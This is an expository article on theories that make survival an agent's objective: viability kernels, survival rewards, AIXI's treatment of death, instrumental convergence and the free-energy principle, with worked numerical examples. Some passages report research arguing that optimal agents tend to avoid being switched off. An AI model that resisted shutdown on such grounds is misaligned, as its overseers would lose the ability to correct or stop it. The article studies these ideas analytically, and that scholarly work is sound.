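# Survival as an agent's objective: avoiding death states, the free-energy principle, empowerment and maximum occupancy

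## Death as a state that cannot be left

Survival-based theories of behaviour start from the idea that an agent needs no goal beyond staying in states where it can go on living and acting. Versions of this idea exist in cybernetics (the mid-century study of control in animals and machines), neuroscience and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical reward. An animal that fails to eat ends up dead, a state in which no action makes any difference, so its search for food should follow from avoiding that state. These theories therefore leave food out of the animal's goals, where an explanation of the search would ordinarily include it. Researchers have expressed this idea mathematically in several ways, and they disagree about what exactly is bad about being dead.

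### States, actions and probabilities

An agent is anything that selects actions in surroundings that respond to them, such as an animal, a robot or a simulated creature on a grid. A state describes everything about the agent and its world that affects what happens next, such as a creature's position and remaining energy. An action is one of the options available to the agent in a given state, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

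A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the past matters only through its effect on the present. A fixed policy leaves no choices to make, so the model becomes a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for moving between states.

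Many of these models also give the agent a numerical reward at each step, and the agent tries to maximize the total. Over an endless future the total can be infinite, so modellers usually multiply a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now if γ is 0.9, and about 90% as much if γ is 0.99.

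In these models, death is an absorbing state, meaning that once the agent enters it, every action leads back to it with probability 1. *Safe Value Functions* (2021), a work on controllers that must never let a system fail, uses a standard device in which a failed system enters a "sink" state and stays there forever. Time steps continue after death, so a theory that sums a quantity over the future has to assign a number to those steps.

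The remaining definitions come from information theory. The entropy of a probability distribution *p* is its average unpredictability,

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x),$$

which the natural logarithm gives in nats and a base-2 logarithm in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, or one bit, and a certain outcome has none. Surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an observation or state, so a one-in-a-thousand event carries 6.9 nats of it. The word does not refer to the felt emotion, and the amount depends on the model: an event can be surprising under one model and routine under another. The Kullback-Leibler divergence,

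$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

is the extra surprise, on average, of someone who expects *q* when the truth is *p*. It is zero only when the two agree, and infinite when *p* gives some chance to an outcome that *q* rules out.

### From essential variables to the viability kernel

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave an early version of the idea in *Design for a Brain* (1952). Matter and energy are conserved in every transformation, he noted, so a physical description of a dying animal contains no obvious moment at which anything ends. But a live horse and a dead one sell for different prices, and Ashby wanted an objective definition of the difference.

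Ashby defined survival using what he called essential variables. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is a trivial change, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 mm of mercury to 30, he will soon be dead. Essential variables are also closely linked. If a rat's pulse has dropped to zero, its breathing will stop, its temperature will fall to that of the room and bacteria will multiply in its tissues. An experimenter can find the essential variables without any prior theory, by starting members of a species from many different conditions and watching which disturbances fade and which grow until the animal has turned into something very different. Ashby thought it was enough that this method gives a rough order of importance, with no sharp line between essential and inessential variables.

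Survival then means that no essential variable leaves its limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps these variables within them. Ashby's first examples were reflexes of the kind that the physiologist Walter Cannon had called homeostatic, such as those that keep blood glucose between about 0.06% and 0.18%. He then extended the definition to learning. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may stalk it or walk into it, but an experienced cat adjusts its distance so that its skin stays neither too hot nor too cold. He also went through the parts of a car (roof, springs, brakes, headlights) to show that each narrows the range of some bodily variable.

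He also saw where the definition might fail, and asked whether it made the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes the better adapted of the two. He answered cautiously that survival is the proper measure for simple organisms, if behaviour that serves to continue the species is excluded, and that it fits some of what humans do. That is a large exclusion for a theory of animal behaviour, because it leaves out reproduction.

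Viability theory, developed by the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, turned the same idea into a branch of mathematics. *Overview and Organization* (Aubin, 2011), the first chapter of his book with Alexandre Bayen and Patrick Saint-Pierre, traces the theory to a 1976 attempt to translate the title of Jacques Monod's *Chance and Necessity* into mathematics. Chance became the condition that the state may move in any of several directions, and necessity the condition that it must always stay inside a set *K* of permitted states. Aubin, too, names Cannon's homeostasis as a forerunner, and *K* corresponds closely to the region in which Ashby's essential variables are within their limits.

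A system can stay viable without optimising anything. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) contrasts this approach with optimal control, which needs a decision-maker who can score each possible future and choose among them at the start. A viable system only has to respect the constraints at each instant. It can keep behaving as before until it reaches the edge of the permitted region, where it faces a crisis and dies unless it can change its behaviour or enlarge the region.

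Waiting until the edge to act works only if the agent can stay inside the limits from every state within them. Often it can't. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the agent alive indefinitely. *Viability and Capturability* (Aubin, 2011) defines it formally as the set of starting states in *K*, the set of states within the limits, from which at least one possible evolution remains in *K* for all time. From the rest of *K*, which Aubin notes Henri Poincaré called the shadow, every evolution leaves *K* in finite time.

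A creature can be in the shadow while it still seems healthy. Suppose it lives in a corridor with a food source that never runs out at one end and a wall six steps away at the other. It carries ten units of energy when full and burns one unit per time step, whether it walks one step or stands still. It dies when its energy reaches zero, unless it reaches the food on that same time step and fills up again. If it leaves the food full and walks five steps, it has five units left and can just get back. If it takes the sixth step to the wall, it has four units left and will die two steps short of the food, even if it turns back immediately.

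The creature's sixth step made its death unavoidable, and it died at the tenth. For those four steps it was still alive, with a reserve above zero, and was walking in the right direction, but no policy could have saved it. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) contains a similar case, a toy spaceship with a state in which it has not crashed but is certain to.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes how to find the kernel by repeated trimming in systems with a finite grid of states and actions. In the corridor, the first round removes every state from which all actions lead to death on the next step. These are the states with one unit left and at least two steps to go. The second round removes the states from which all actions lead to death or to a state already removed, which are those with two units left and at least three steps to go. After five rounds, there are no more states to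 remove. The procedure has then removed fifteen of the sixty combinations of distance and reserve away from the food, and the kernel consists of the states in which the reserve is at least as large as the distance.

The kernel does not rank the states inside it. The toy spaceship also has a state in which it is safe forever but from which it can never again reach the other safe states. By the standard of viability, this state is as good as any other in the kernel. A theory that treats a confined life as worse than an open one needs a criterion other than viability.

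### A creature that is fed, hungry or dead

In the corridor, the creature knows exactly what effect each step will have. Real animals are subject to chance, so a smaller example that includes it is useful for comparing the theories. A creature is fed, hungry or dead, and at each step it moves between these states with the following probabilities.

| Now | Next: fed | Next: hungry | Next: dead |
|---|---|---|---|
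| Fed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hungry | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is a Markov chain, so the creature makes no choices; its policy is already in the numbers. Write *L*<sub>F</sub> for the expected number of steps until death when it is fed and *L*<sub>H</sub> for the number when it is hungry. Each is one step plus the expected remainder from wherever that step leads:

$$L_F = 1 + 0.8\,L_F + 0.2\,L_H, \qquad L_H = 1 + 0.5\,L_F + 0.4\,L_H.$$

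The first equation gives *L*<sub>F</sub> = *L*<sub>H</sub> + 5. Substituting this into the second gives an expected life of 35 steps from the hungry state, and so 40 from the fed state. The creature can die only when hungry, but its expected life is just five steps shorter when hungry than when fed, because it usually finds food again.

Both living states lie outside any strict viability kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the kernel for random systems as the states from which the agent can avoid failure at all times "almost surely", that is, with probability 1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a policy that avoids failure however an adversary disturbs the system. The creature meets neither standard, since a run of bad luck will kill it sooner or later. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) faces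 the same difficulty because its random disturbances are unbounded, so it uses a kernel over a finite horizon, which excludes the states from which failure within that time is highly likely whatever the agent does. Over ten steps, the fed creature survives with probability 0.80 and the hungry one with probability 0.69, so with a threshold of 0.75 only the fed state counts as viable. Which states count as viable therefore depends on the choice of horizon and threshold.

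A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities for the states that stays the same after another step. In many chains, it describes how much of its time the system spends in each state in the long run. For this creature, the probability of being dead grows at each step by a tenth of the probability of being hungry, so in a stationary distribution the probability of being hungry must be zero. Fed creatures keep becoming hungry, so the probability of being fed must also be zero, which means the only stationary distribution puts probability 1 on death.

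That is correct but doesn't describe how the creature lives. The mathematics of processes that are bound to end offers a more useful description, the quasi-stationary distribution. This is a distribution over the living states that stays the same from step to step among those still alive. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) surveys this mathematics for populations heading towards extinction. Darroch and Seneta had proved that exactly one such distribution exists for chains with finitely many states in which every living state can lead to every other.

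It takes a few lines to find. Suppose a share *q* of the living creatures is fed and the rest hungry. One step later, 0.8*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) of them are fed, and 1 − 0.1(1 − *q*) of them are alive at all. The share stays the same if

$$q = \frac{0.5 + 0.3q}{0.9 + 0.1q}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q^2 + 6q - 5 = 0,$$

and the solution between 0 and 1 is √14 − 3, or about 0.74. Among survivors, then, about 74% are fed and 26% hungry. A tenth of the hungry ones die at each step, which makes a death rate of about 2.6% a step.

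Of a thousand creatures that all start out fed, about 76 remain after a hundred steps, some 56 of them fed and 20 hungry. After two hundred steps only five or six remain, but each still has a 74% chance of being fed rather than hungry. Méléard and Villemonais prove in general that a process that starts in a quasi-stationary distribution has a constant risk of ending. They connect this with the mortality plateau, the observation that human death rates, long thought to climb exponentially with age, rise more slowly or even level off among the very old.

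The quasi-stationary distribution is informative about an actual life when the process settles into it sooner than the process typically ends. If settling takes longer, the distribution describes only extremely rare survivors. The survey stresses that both situations occur. The three-state creature settles quickly enough. Whether it begins fed or hungry, its probabilities of being fed or hungry, given survival, are within one percentage point of their final values after four steps, and it then lives a few dozen more steps on average.

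Anyone who argues from the states in which an organism is usually found must mean something like this distribution, because in the literal long run the organism is dead. The distribution also depends on which survival condition is chosen. Among creatures alive at some late step, 74% are fed, compared with 77% among imaginary creatures that never die, which had to avoid hunger a little more. The difference is small here, but an argument about what living things "must" do can switch between these conditions without anyone noticing.

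### Four objectives and two questions

There are four proposals for what an agent in such a world might pursue. A survival-reward agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it is alive and 0 when it is dead, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Under the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, an agent acts to keep its surprise low, and the states it expects are those in which it is alive. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its later states or observations, and an agent can seek out states where empowerment is high. Under the maximum occupancy principle, agents maximise the entropy of their future paths of actions and states.

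A survival reward makes death bad by definition. The other objectives have to derive this from something else, so whether death is bad may vary between worlds and depends on what one assumes about the agent and its surroundings. In the bottom row of the table above, the entropy one step ahead is 0.50 nats for the fed creature, 0.94 for the hungry one and zero for the dead one, so an agent that seeks entropy has a reason to stay alive. But the zero comes from the modeller's decision to give a dead creature a single, unchanging state. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) objects that a real body breaks down into its surroundings when it dies, which is a state of higher entropy. It argues that, on this more physical picture, death ought to attract an entropy-seeking agent unless the agent already has some distinction between itself and the world.

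## Rewarding an agent for staying alive

The plainest of the four objectives is the survival reward, 1 for each living step and 0 after death. An agent that lives for exactly *T* steps collects a total of

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}=\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

*T* usually depends on chance, so the agent maximises its expected discounted lifetime, which is the average of this quantity over the lives its policy might lead to. An agent that never dies collects 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

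Discounting has the same effect as adding a constant risk of death. Suppose a random accident, unrelated to anything the agent does, kills it with probability 1 − γ at each step. This multiplies its chance of being alive *t* steps from now by γ^*t*, the same factor by which discounting multiplies the reward at that step. The expected discounted lifetime is therefore the ordinary expected lifetime with this risk added. For the creature that is fed, hungry or dead, the expected lifetime without discounting is 40 steps from the fed state and 35 from the hungry one. Discounting cuts these to 29.0 and 25.5 if γ is 0.99, and to 8.4 and 7.4 if γ is 0.9.

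A low discount factor can lead the agent to choose certain death over a good chance of living forever. Suppose it can either eat from a store that will last twenty steps or set off for a place where food never runs out, taking a 30% risk of dying at once. If γ is 0.9, the store is worth 8.8 and the journey 7, so the agent stays and starves after twenty steps. If γ is 0.99, the store is worth 18 and the journey 70, so it leaves.

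The agent has no preference among equally safe ways of living. In the corridor with food at one end, a creature that stands beside the food forever earns 1 at every step, and so does one that keeps walking five steps out and five steps back forever. In a world without chance, every state in the viability kernel has the same value, 1/(1 − γ), so the survival reward, like the kernel itself, does not rank these states. It does rank the doomed states, favouring those from which the agent can survive longest.

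The tie breaks as soon as walking carries any risk. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal fall, endless walking is worth 9.91 when γ is 0.9, and standing still is worth 10. The difference is small, but an agent that maximises its reward will always stand still and never leave the food. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) used a related agent, rewarded for food, as a baseline, and that agent spent most of its time at one food source.

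### Why the zero point matters

The numbers 1 and 0 look like an arbitrary choice of scale, and in one respect they are. Suppose the agent receives *a* for each living step and *d* for each dead one, and write *L* for its expected discounted lifetime. The weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the dead steps have whatever weight the living ones leave over. The agent's expected total is

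$$aL + d\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-L\right) = \frac{d}{1-\gamma} + (a-d)L.$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so the agent's behaviour depends only on whether *a* is larger than *d*. Rewards of 1 and 0 lead to the same choices as rewards of 101 and 100, or of 0 and −1.

If each living step earns −1 and death earns 0, the agent instead tries to die as soon as it can. A full creature beside the food in the corridor dies soonest if it walks away and never returns. It then lives ten more steps, for a total of −6.5 if γ is 0.9, whereas living forever would bring −10. A designer can set up these rewards by accident. A program that stops when the agent dies sets *d* to zero, even if the designer never considered it, and adding a reward of −1 per step to make the agent hurry then gives it a reason to die.

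Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a hidden zero of this kind in AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general learner. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept (an observation together with a reward). It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run AIXI, so researchers use it only in proofs.

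AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, because some programs run forever without producing another output and no general method can weed them out. Mathematicians call such an incomplete distribution a semimeasure. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance of death:

$$L_\nu = 1 - \sum_{e}\nu(e \mid \text{history, action}),$$

where ν is the model of the environment and the sum runs over all possible percepts *e*. An agent that receives no percept has nothing to respond to, so it never acts again.

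The more familiar definition of death is an absorbing state, in which the environment repeats one "death-percept" forever. If that percept carries a reward of 0, every policy has the same value under this definition as under the semimeasure definition. An agent that models its world with semimeasures therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, even though its model doesn't assign death a reward.

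Two further theorems concern an agent that already knows how its world works and has at least one action whose value isn't zero. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent won't take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best. Subtracting a constant from every reward ordinarily doesn't change an agent's choices, as the formula above shows, because the reward for death falls by the same amount, but a semimeasure model has no reward for death to subtract from. A designer who adds an explicit death state can set its value separately.

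Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a preference for death could serve as a safety device, because an AI system that had it would destroy itself once it was able to do so, before it could improve itself further. They concede that a suicidal system would itself be dangerous.

### Surviving makes the agent more confident

The same work also considers agents that have to learn how dangerous their world is. For any risky environment, one can construct a safe version by removing the chance of death and scaling up the probabilities of the remaining percepts until they add to 1. Everything the agent can perceive fits the safe version at least as well as the true environment, and each time the agent survives a real risk, the evidence shifts towards the safe version. Only the agent's death could shift the evidence back, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

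Suppose the fed-or-hungry creature initially gives equal probability to the true hypothesis, that hunger kills with probability 0.1 at each step, and the false one, that hunger is harmless. Each hungry step it survives multiplies the odds of the true hypothesis by 0.9. An average life contains ten hungry steps. After surviving ten, the creature gives the true hypothesis a probability of 26%, and after twenty, 11%. This probability falls faster if the creature gets hungry more often.

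Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero however dangerous the environment is. AIXI can still believe that actions it avoids may be deadly. In their example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence for the twin in which jumping is harmless, and it goes on treating the cliff as possibly deadly. An agent that takes risks and happens to live loses this caution. The theorem applies to a learner that starts with the safe twin among its hypotheses. An animal born with a fear of heights might not have that hypothesis, and would be better off without it.

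### How large a penalty for death has to be

In AIXI's world, a fatal action brings no reward, because the agent never receives the percept that would contain the reward. If a fatal action gives some reward before the agent dies, an agent with non-negative rewards may well take it. Designers usually deal with this by subtracting a penalty for failure, and *Safe Value Functions* works out how large the penalty must be.

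Its smallest example has one living state and two actions. One action keeps the agent alive and gives a reward of 0. The other gives a reward of 1 but leads to failure, with a penalty *p* one step later. The agent compares 0 with 1 − γ*p*, so it stays alive if *p* is greater than 1/γ and takes the fatal action if *p* is smaller. The example sets γ to 0.1, so the threshold is 10.

The threshold grows quickly with the delay before the penalty. Suppose the far wall of the corridor holds a one-off reward of 1, nothing else gives any reward, and a creature reaches the wall with four steps left to live. The penalty is then four steps away, so it must exceed 1/γ⁴ to outweigh the reward. That is about 1.5 if γ is 0.9, 16 if γ is 0.5 and 10,000 if γ is 0.1.

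*Safe Value Functions* proves that, in a deterministic world, there is always a finite penalty for failure large enough to keep every optimal policy inside the viability kernel, provided that there is a limit *T*<sub>f</sub> on how long failure can be delayed from any doomed state. These policies get as much reward there as they would if failure were forbidden. Raising the penalty beyond this threshold does no harm, at least in theory. The formula for the threshold contains the factor 1/γ^(*T*<sub>f</sub>), so the penalty may have to be very large if the agent looks only a short way ahead compared with *T*<sub>f</sub>.

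Looking further ahead helps only up to a point. In another example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the safe far end, but gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the near edge. Let τ be the time over which the weight of a future reward drops to about 37%. For a fall lasting one unit of time, and the shelf length and speed used in the plots, the formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4,400 when τ is 0.1 and 4.4 when τ is 1. The minimum rises again to 5.4 when τ is 10, because a far-sighted robot gives more weight to the penalty but also to the reward it loses while moving along the shelf.

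The minimum penalty for failure also depends on how the designer defines the task's reward. *Safe Value Functions* simulates a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. If the only reward is 1 for sitting at the right point in orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. If the satellite earns 1 for being near the right altitude at any speed, it can collect rewards on paths that already lead to failure, and the minimum penalty is 111. If it instead loses 1 whenever it moves fast and also loses reward for using thrust, parts of the viability kernel have negative rewards, and the minimum is 136.

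A survival-reward agent has no use for a penalty. Its expected discounted lifetime is (1 − E[γ^*T*])/(1 − γ), where E stands for the average over possible lives, and a penalty at death subtracts *p*E[γ^*T*]. Its total is then

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+p\right)\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T].$$

For any positive penalty *p*, the best policy is the one that minimizes E[γ^*T*], which is also the best policy without a penalty. The penalty can change the best policy only when the agent is also rewarded for something other than being alive.

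Penalties also work less well when some risk is unavoidable or acceptable. Suppose the designer in the two-action example will accept a discounted risk of 0.01. The best policy within that limit takes the fatal action 10% of the time. No penalty reliably produces this policy, because the agent always takes the fatal action when the penalty is below 10 and never takes it when the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions is equally good. *Safe Value Functions* leaves random worlds to later work, but predicts that penalties will make behaviour worse in those where no policy is completely safe, as is the case for the fed-or-hungry creature and for every animal.

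### Survival as a by-product of other goals

An agent may also avoid death without being rewarded for staying alive, because it can achieve most goals only while alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed self-preservation among the means that would serve almost any goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of part of this claim for Markov decision processes.

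The states, actions and transition probabilities are fixed, and only the reward function varies. A reward function gives a number to each state, including the dead one, and shuffling those numbers among the states produces other reward functions. "Most" reward functions favour one outcome over another if, for every starting function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the first outcome as favour the second.

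Suppose an agent can either settle forever in one of three places or die, and each of these four outcomes has a different reward. The four rewards can be assigned in 24 ways, and death gets the highest in six of them. In the other 18, an agent maximising its long-run average reward does best to stay alive. The proof is that if a reward function makes death the best outcome, swapping death's reward with that of one of the three places gives a function that favours staying alive, so functions that favour death can never be in the majority.

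The general theorem compares sets of long-run patterns, where a pattern is the share of time the agent ends up spending in each state. Suppose swapping pairs of states can turn every pattern in a first set into a pattern in a second, and no other pattern that could be uniquely best shares a state with either set. Then most reward functions favour ending up in the second set, which is at least as large. A corollary covers death, or any other single terminal state. If the agent can also reach another state where it could stay forever, most reward functions make it optimal not to end up in the terminal state. If it can reach two such states, the majority is strict.

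The theorem concerns optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent observes completely, and the result about terminal states also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. Turner and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0 the tendency disappears because the agent considers only the next state, and death is as likely as any other state to have the highest reward. Turner and colleagues also point out that counting shuffles gives each one equal weight, whereas designers try to write good reward functions and some versions are more likely than others.

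The paper's example is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In one position, going left means immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour not going left, even though few resemble the game's own scoring. But "game over" in this model is a terminal state that shows the final position on the screen, so dying later in a different position leads to a different state. By not going left, the player keeps these later deaths available as options. The result therefore gives the player a reason to avoid immediate death, which is weaker than a reason to stay alive indefinitely.

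Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would tend to avoid being switched off, but this depends on how the model represents shutdown. They note that models of an agent's task often make shutdown a terminal state, in which case the corollary applies. If the model lets an operator restart the machine later, other states can follow shutdown, and the corollary does not imply that the agent would tend to avoid it. Some models can even favour shutdown. If the agent has three places to settle and ten ways of shutting down, each leading to a different final state that the reward function can distinguish, shutdown is the best outcome in ten-thirteenths of the shuffles.

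In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that arbitrary goals favour survival at all. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a value to each complete way the world might go. He draws these values independently at random from distributions symmetric around the same average. For any two acts in a one-off decision, the difference in expected value is then as likely to be positive as negative, so Sia prefers each with probability one half, even if one would save Sia and the other would destroy it. With four acts available, Sia has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing any given one, including a fatal one.

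The disagreement is partly about what an agent can care about. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so a state is worth the same however the agent reached it. Gallow calls decisions modeled this way "small world" decisions and thinks real agents face "grand world" ones, in which they may also care about the choices they made along the way. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to interrupt the calculation to protect itself.

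The two results differ less than they seem to. Gallow's even odds apply to a choice between two fixed acts with no later choices. When he lets Sia make a series of choices, he finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. Sia then prefers death only if its value is higher than that of every one of several alternatives. If all the values come from the same distribution, death ranks above three alternatives a quarter of the time, as in the shuffling example. It is still disputed whether staying alive leaves more choices open in the decisions that agents face.

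Gallow describes a case in which a preference for having more choices can lead an agent to risk its life. The agent, Sia, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option, while many begin with roulette, so an agent that picks a whole plan at random and sticks to it will probably pull the trigger. An agent that reconsiders at each stage is more likely to play safe, but the preference may still lead it to risk its life.

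He also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, a bias towards keeping one's present desires, which he considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject even that item. They argue that an agent that drops a goal is not irrational, because it has not failed to take the means to any goal it still has. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He examines two accounts, one based on probability and the other on fit, and finds that neither supports the dangerous form of the thesis.

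## The free-energy argument from existence to avoiding surprise

A survival reward makes an agent avoid death because a designer has decided that being alive is worth more than being dead. Friston's free-energy principle is meant to work without that decision. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes it as reversing the question behind many biological theories, which is what things must do in order to exist. The principle instead starts from the assumption that things exist and describes what they must then do. An organism's avoidance of death is supposed to follow from its continued existence.

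The argument has six steps, in roughly the form that van Es and Kirchhoff give it in *Between pebbles and organisms* (2021):

1. An organism's body could be in a vast number of states, but the organism can stay alive in only a few of them. While it lives, it keeps returning to those few. A person's temperature, for example, stays near 37°C.
2. Anyone who comes across a living organism will therefore probably find it in one of these states. This defines a probability distribution, which differs between species, since fish and humans survive in different conditions.
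3. States outside the usual few are improbable and therefore surprising. To stay alive, the organism must keep its surprise low.
4. The world affects the organism through its senses, so these influences must stay within limits too. Van Es and Kirchhoff compare this to an egg-and-spoon race, in which the runner has to limit how much the spoon jolts the egg.
5. The organism can't calculate how surprising its sensory input is, because it would have to consider every possible cause. It can calculate variational free energy, which is never smaller than surprise.
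6. An organism that stays alive therefore looks as if it is minimising free energy.

The claim can be read literally, to mean that the organism makes these calculations, or more weakly, to mean that an observer can describe it as if it did. Van Es and Kirchhoff don't endorse either reading.

### Why free energy is never below surprise

Write *o* for an observation and *x* for its hidden cause. The organism has a model that gives each combination a probability *p*(*o*, *x*), and a belief *q*(*x*) about the cause. Its variational free energy is

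$$F = \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(o,x)}.$$

The joint probability *p*(*o*, *x*) equals *p*(*o*) times *p*(*x* | *o*), the probability of the cause given the observation. Substituting this gives

$$F = -\ln p(o) + D\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid o)\big).$$

The first term is the surprise. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the organism's belief and the correct one, is never negative, so free energy is at least as large as surprise. The two are equal only when the belief is correct.

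Suppose food is present with probability 0.5, and a creature notices a smell with probability 0.8 if the food is there and 0.2 if it isn't. The overall probability of a smell is 0.5, so when the creature smells something, its surprise is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If it hasn't yet revised its 50:50 belief about the food, its free energy is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.916 \text{ nats}.$$

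Given the smell, the correct belief is that food is present with probability 0.8. If the creature adopts this belief, free energy falls to 0.693 nats, the same as the surprise. If it becomes overconfident and is 99% sure that food is present, free energy rises again to 0.874 nats.

Once the belief is correct, the creature can lower its free energy further only by acting to change what it observes. In this example acting doesn't help, because smelling something and smelling nothing both have a probability of 0.5. But if the creature's model gives food a probability of 0.9, a smell has a surprise of 0.30 nats and the absence of a smell has a surprise of 1.35 nats. The creature then has a reason to move to where it can smell food. If its model gives food a probability of 0.1, it has an equally strong reason to move away. The probabilities in the model therefore play the role of rewards in other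 theories.

If the smell had only two possible causes, the creature could calculate its surprise directly. But if fifty independent yes-or-no facts about its surroundings might affect the smell, it would have to add up more than 10¹⁵ combinations. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, explain that free energy replaces this sum with a search for the best belief of some manageable form. If the correct belief doesn't have that form, a gap remains between free energy and surprise.

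The name comes from physics. Variational free energy can also be written as an average energy minus an entropy, which for the unrevised belief is 1.609 − 0.693 nats. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) notes that Helmholtz free energy has the same form. The idea that the brain's variational free energy also has a physical meaning is a further hypothesis.

### Surprise as a slope

The verbal argument relies on the states in which an organism is usually found. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, makes this precise with a result about random motion. A system's state *x* changes through a flow *f*(*x*), which is the average rate and direction of change at that point, plus random fluctuations of strength Γ. If the system settles into a steady state with distribution *p*(*x*), then

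$$f(x) = (Q-\Gamma)\,\nabla \Im(x), \qquad \Im(x) = -\ln p(x),$$

where ∇ℑ points in the direction in which surprise rises most steeply. The Γ term moves the system downhill, towards more probable states, and so counteracts the scattering caused by the fluctuations. The *Q* term, called solenoidal flow, moves it around contours of equal surprise, neither up nor down.

Suppose a body's temperature drifts back towards 37°C at a rate proportional to its distance from 37°C, while random disturbances push it up and down. The temperature settles into a normal distribution around 37°C, say with a standard deviation of half a degree. Surprise is then 2 nats above its minimum at 38°C and 18 nats above it at 40°C. At every temperature, the drift equals Γ times the downward slope of surprise, as in the equation.

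The same calculation works for a room with a thermostat. It doesn't explain why the temperature returns to 37°C, because the distribution and its slope were both derived from the assumption that it does.

To bring in perception and action, Friston divides the system into four parts. Internal states belong to the organism and external states to its world. The world affects the organism through sensory states, and the organism affects the world through active states. The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket, which means that once they are known, the external states give no further information about the internal ones. (Whether such blankets are real boundaries is a separate dispute.) The central claim, the free energy lemma, is that the internal and active states of such a system change in the direction that lowers free energy. The internal states can then count as beliefs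 about the world.

### When death is the least surprising state

Friston defines the steady-state distribution as the distribution over states in the limit as time goes to infinity. For any mortal creature, such as the one that is fed, hungry or dead, this distribution gives death a probability of 1. Death then has zero surprise and being fed or hungry has infinite surprise, so an agent that minimised its surprise under this distribution would try to die.

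One obvious repair is to count only creatures that are still alive, which leads to the quasi-stationary distribution. The other is to count the states a creature passes through in a limited time, including any steps it spends dead. The table gives the surprise of each state in nats. The limited-time values are for creatures that start out fed.

| Distribution | Fed | Hungry | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
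| Infinite time | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| First 100 steps | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| First 10 steps | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Survivors only | 0.3 | 1.4 | infinite |

Death is infinitely surprising under a distribution over survivors' states, but only because that distribution excludes the dead and so gives death zero probability. If the dead are included and the time span is limited, how surprising death is depends on the length of the span. With an average lifespan of forty steps, death is the most surprising state over ten steps but the least surprising over a hundred.

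The published versions handle this differently. In the verbal argument, van Es and Kirchhoff count only living organisms, because they define the usual states as those in which the organism remains intact. They also limit the time span, explaining in a footnote that organisms are never strictly in steady states and that the term only means their states had a certain distribution over some period, such as a 24-hour cycle. A day is short compared with the lives of most animals, so this choice keeps death improbable.

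Friston's monograph uses the infinite-time limit, although NESS, its abbreviation for nonequilibrium steady state, can also stand for "Nearly Ergodic Steady-State" according to a footnote. A system is ergodic if the time it spends in each state matches that state's probability in the long run. To show how a distribution settles down, Friston asks readers to imagine themselves ten years from now, and then ten years and an hour from now. These two futures are hard to tell apart. Two futures an hour apart would be even more alike after two centuries, because the reader would be dead in both.

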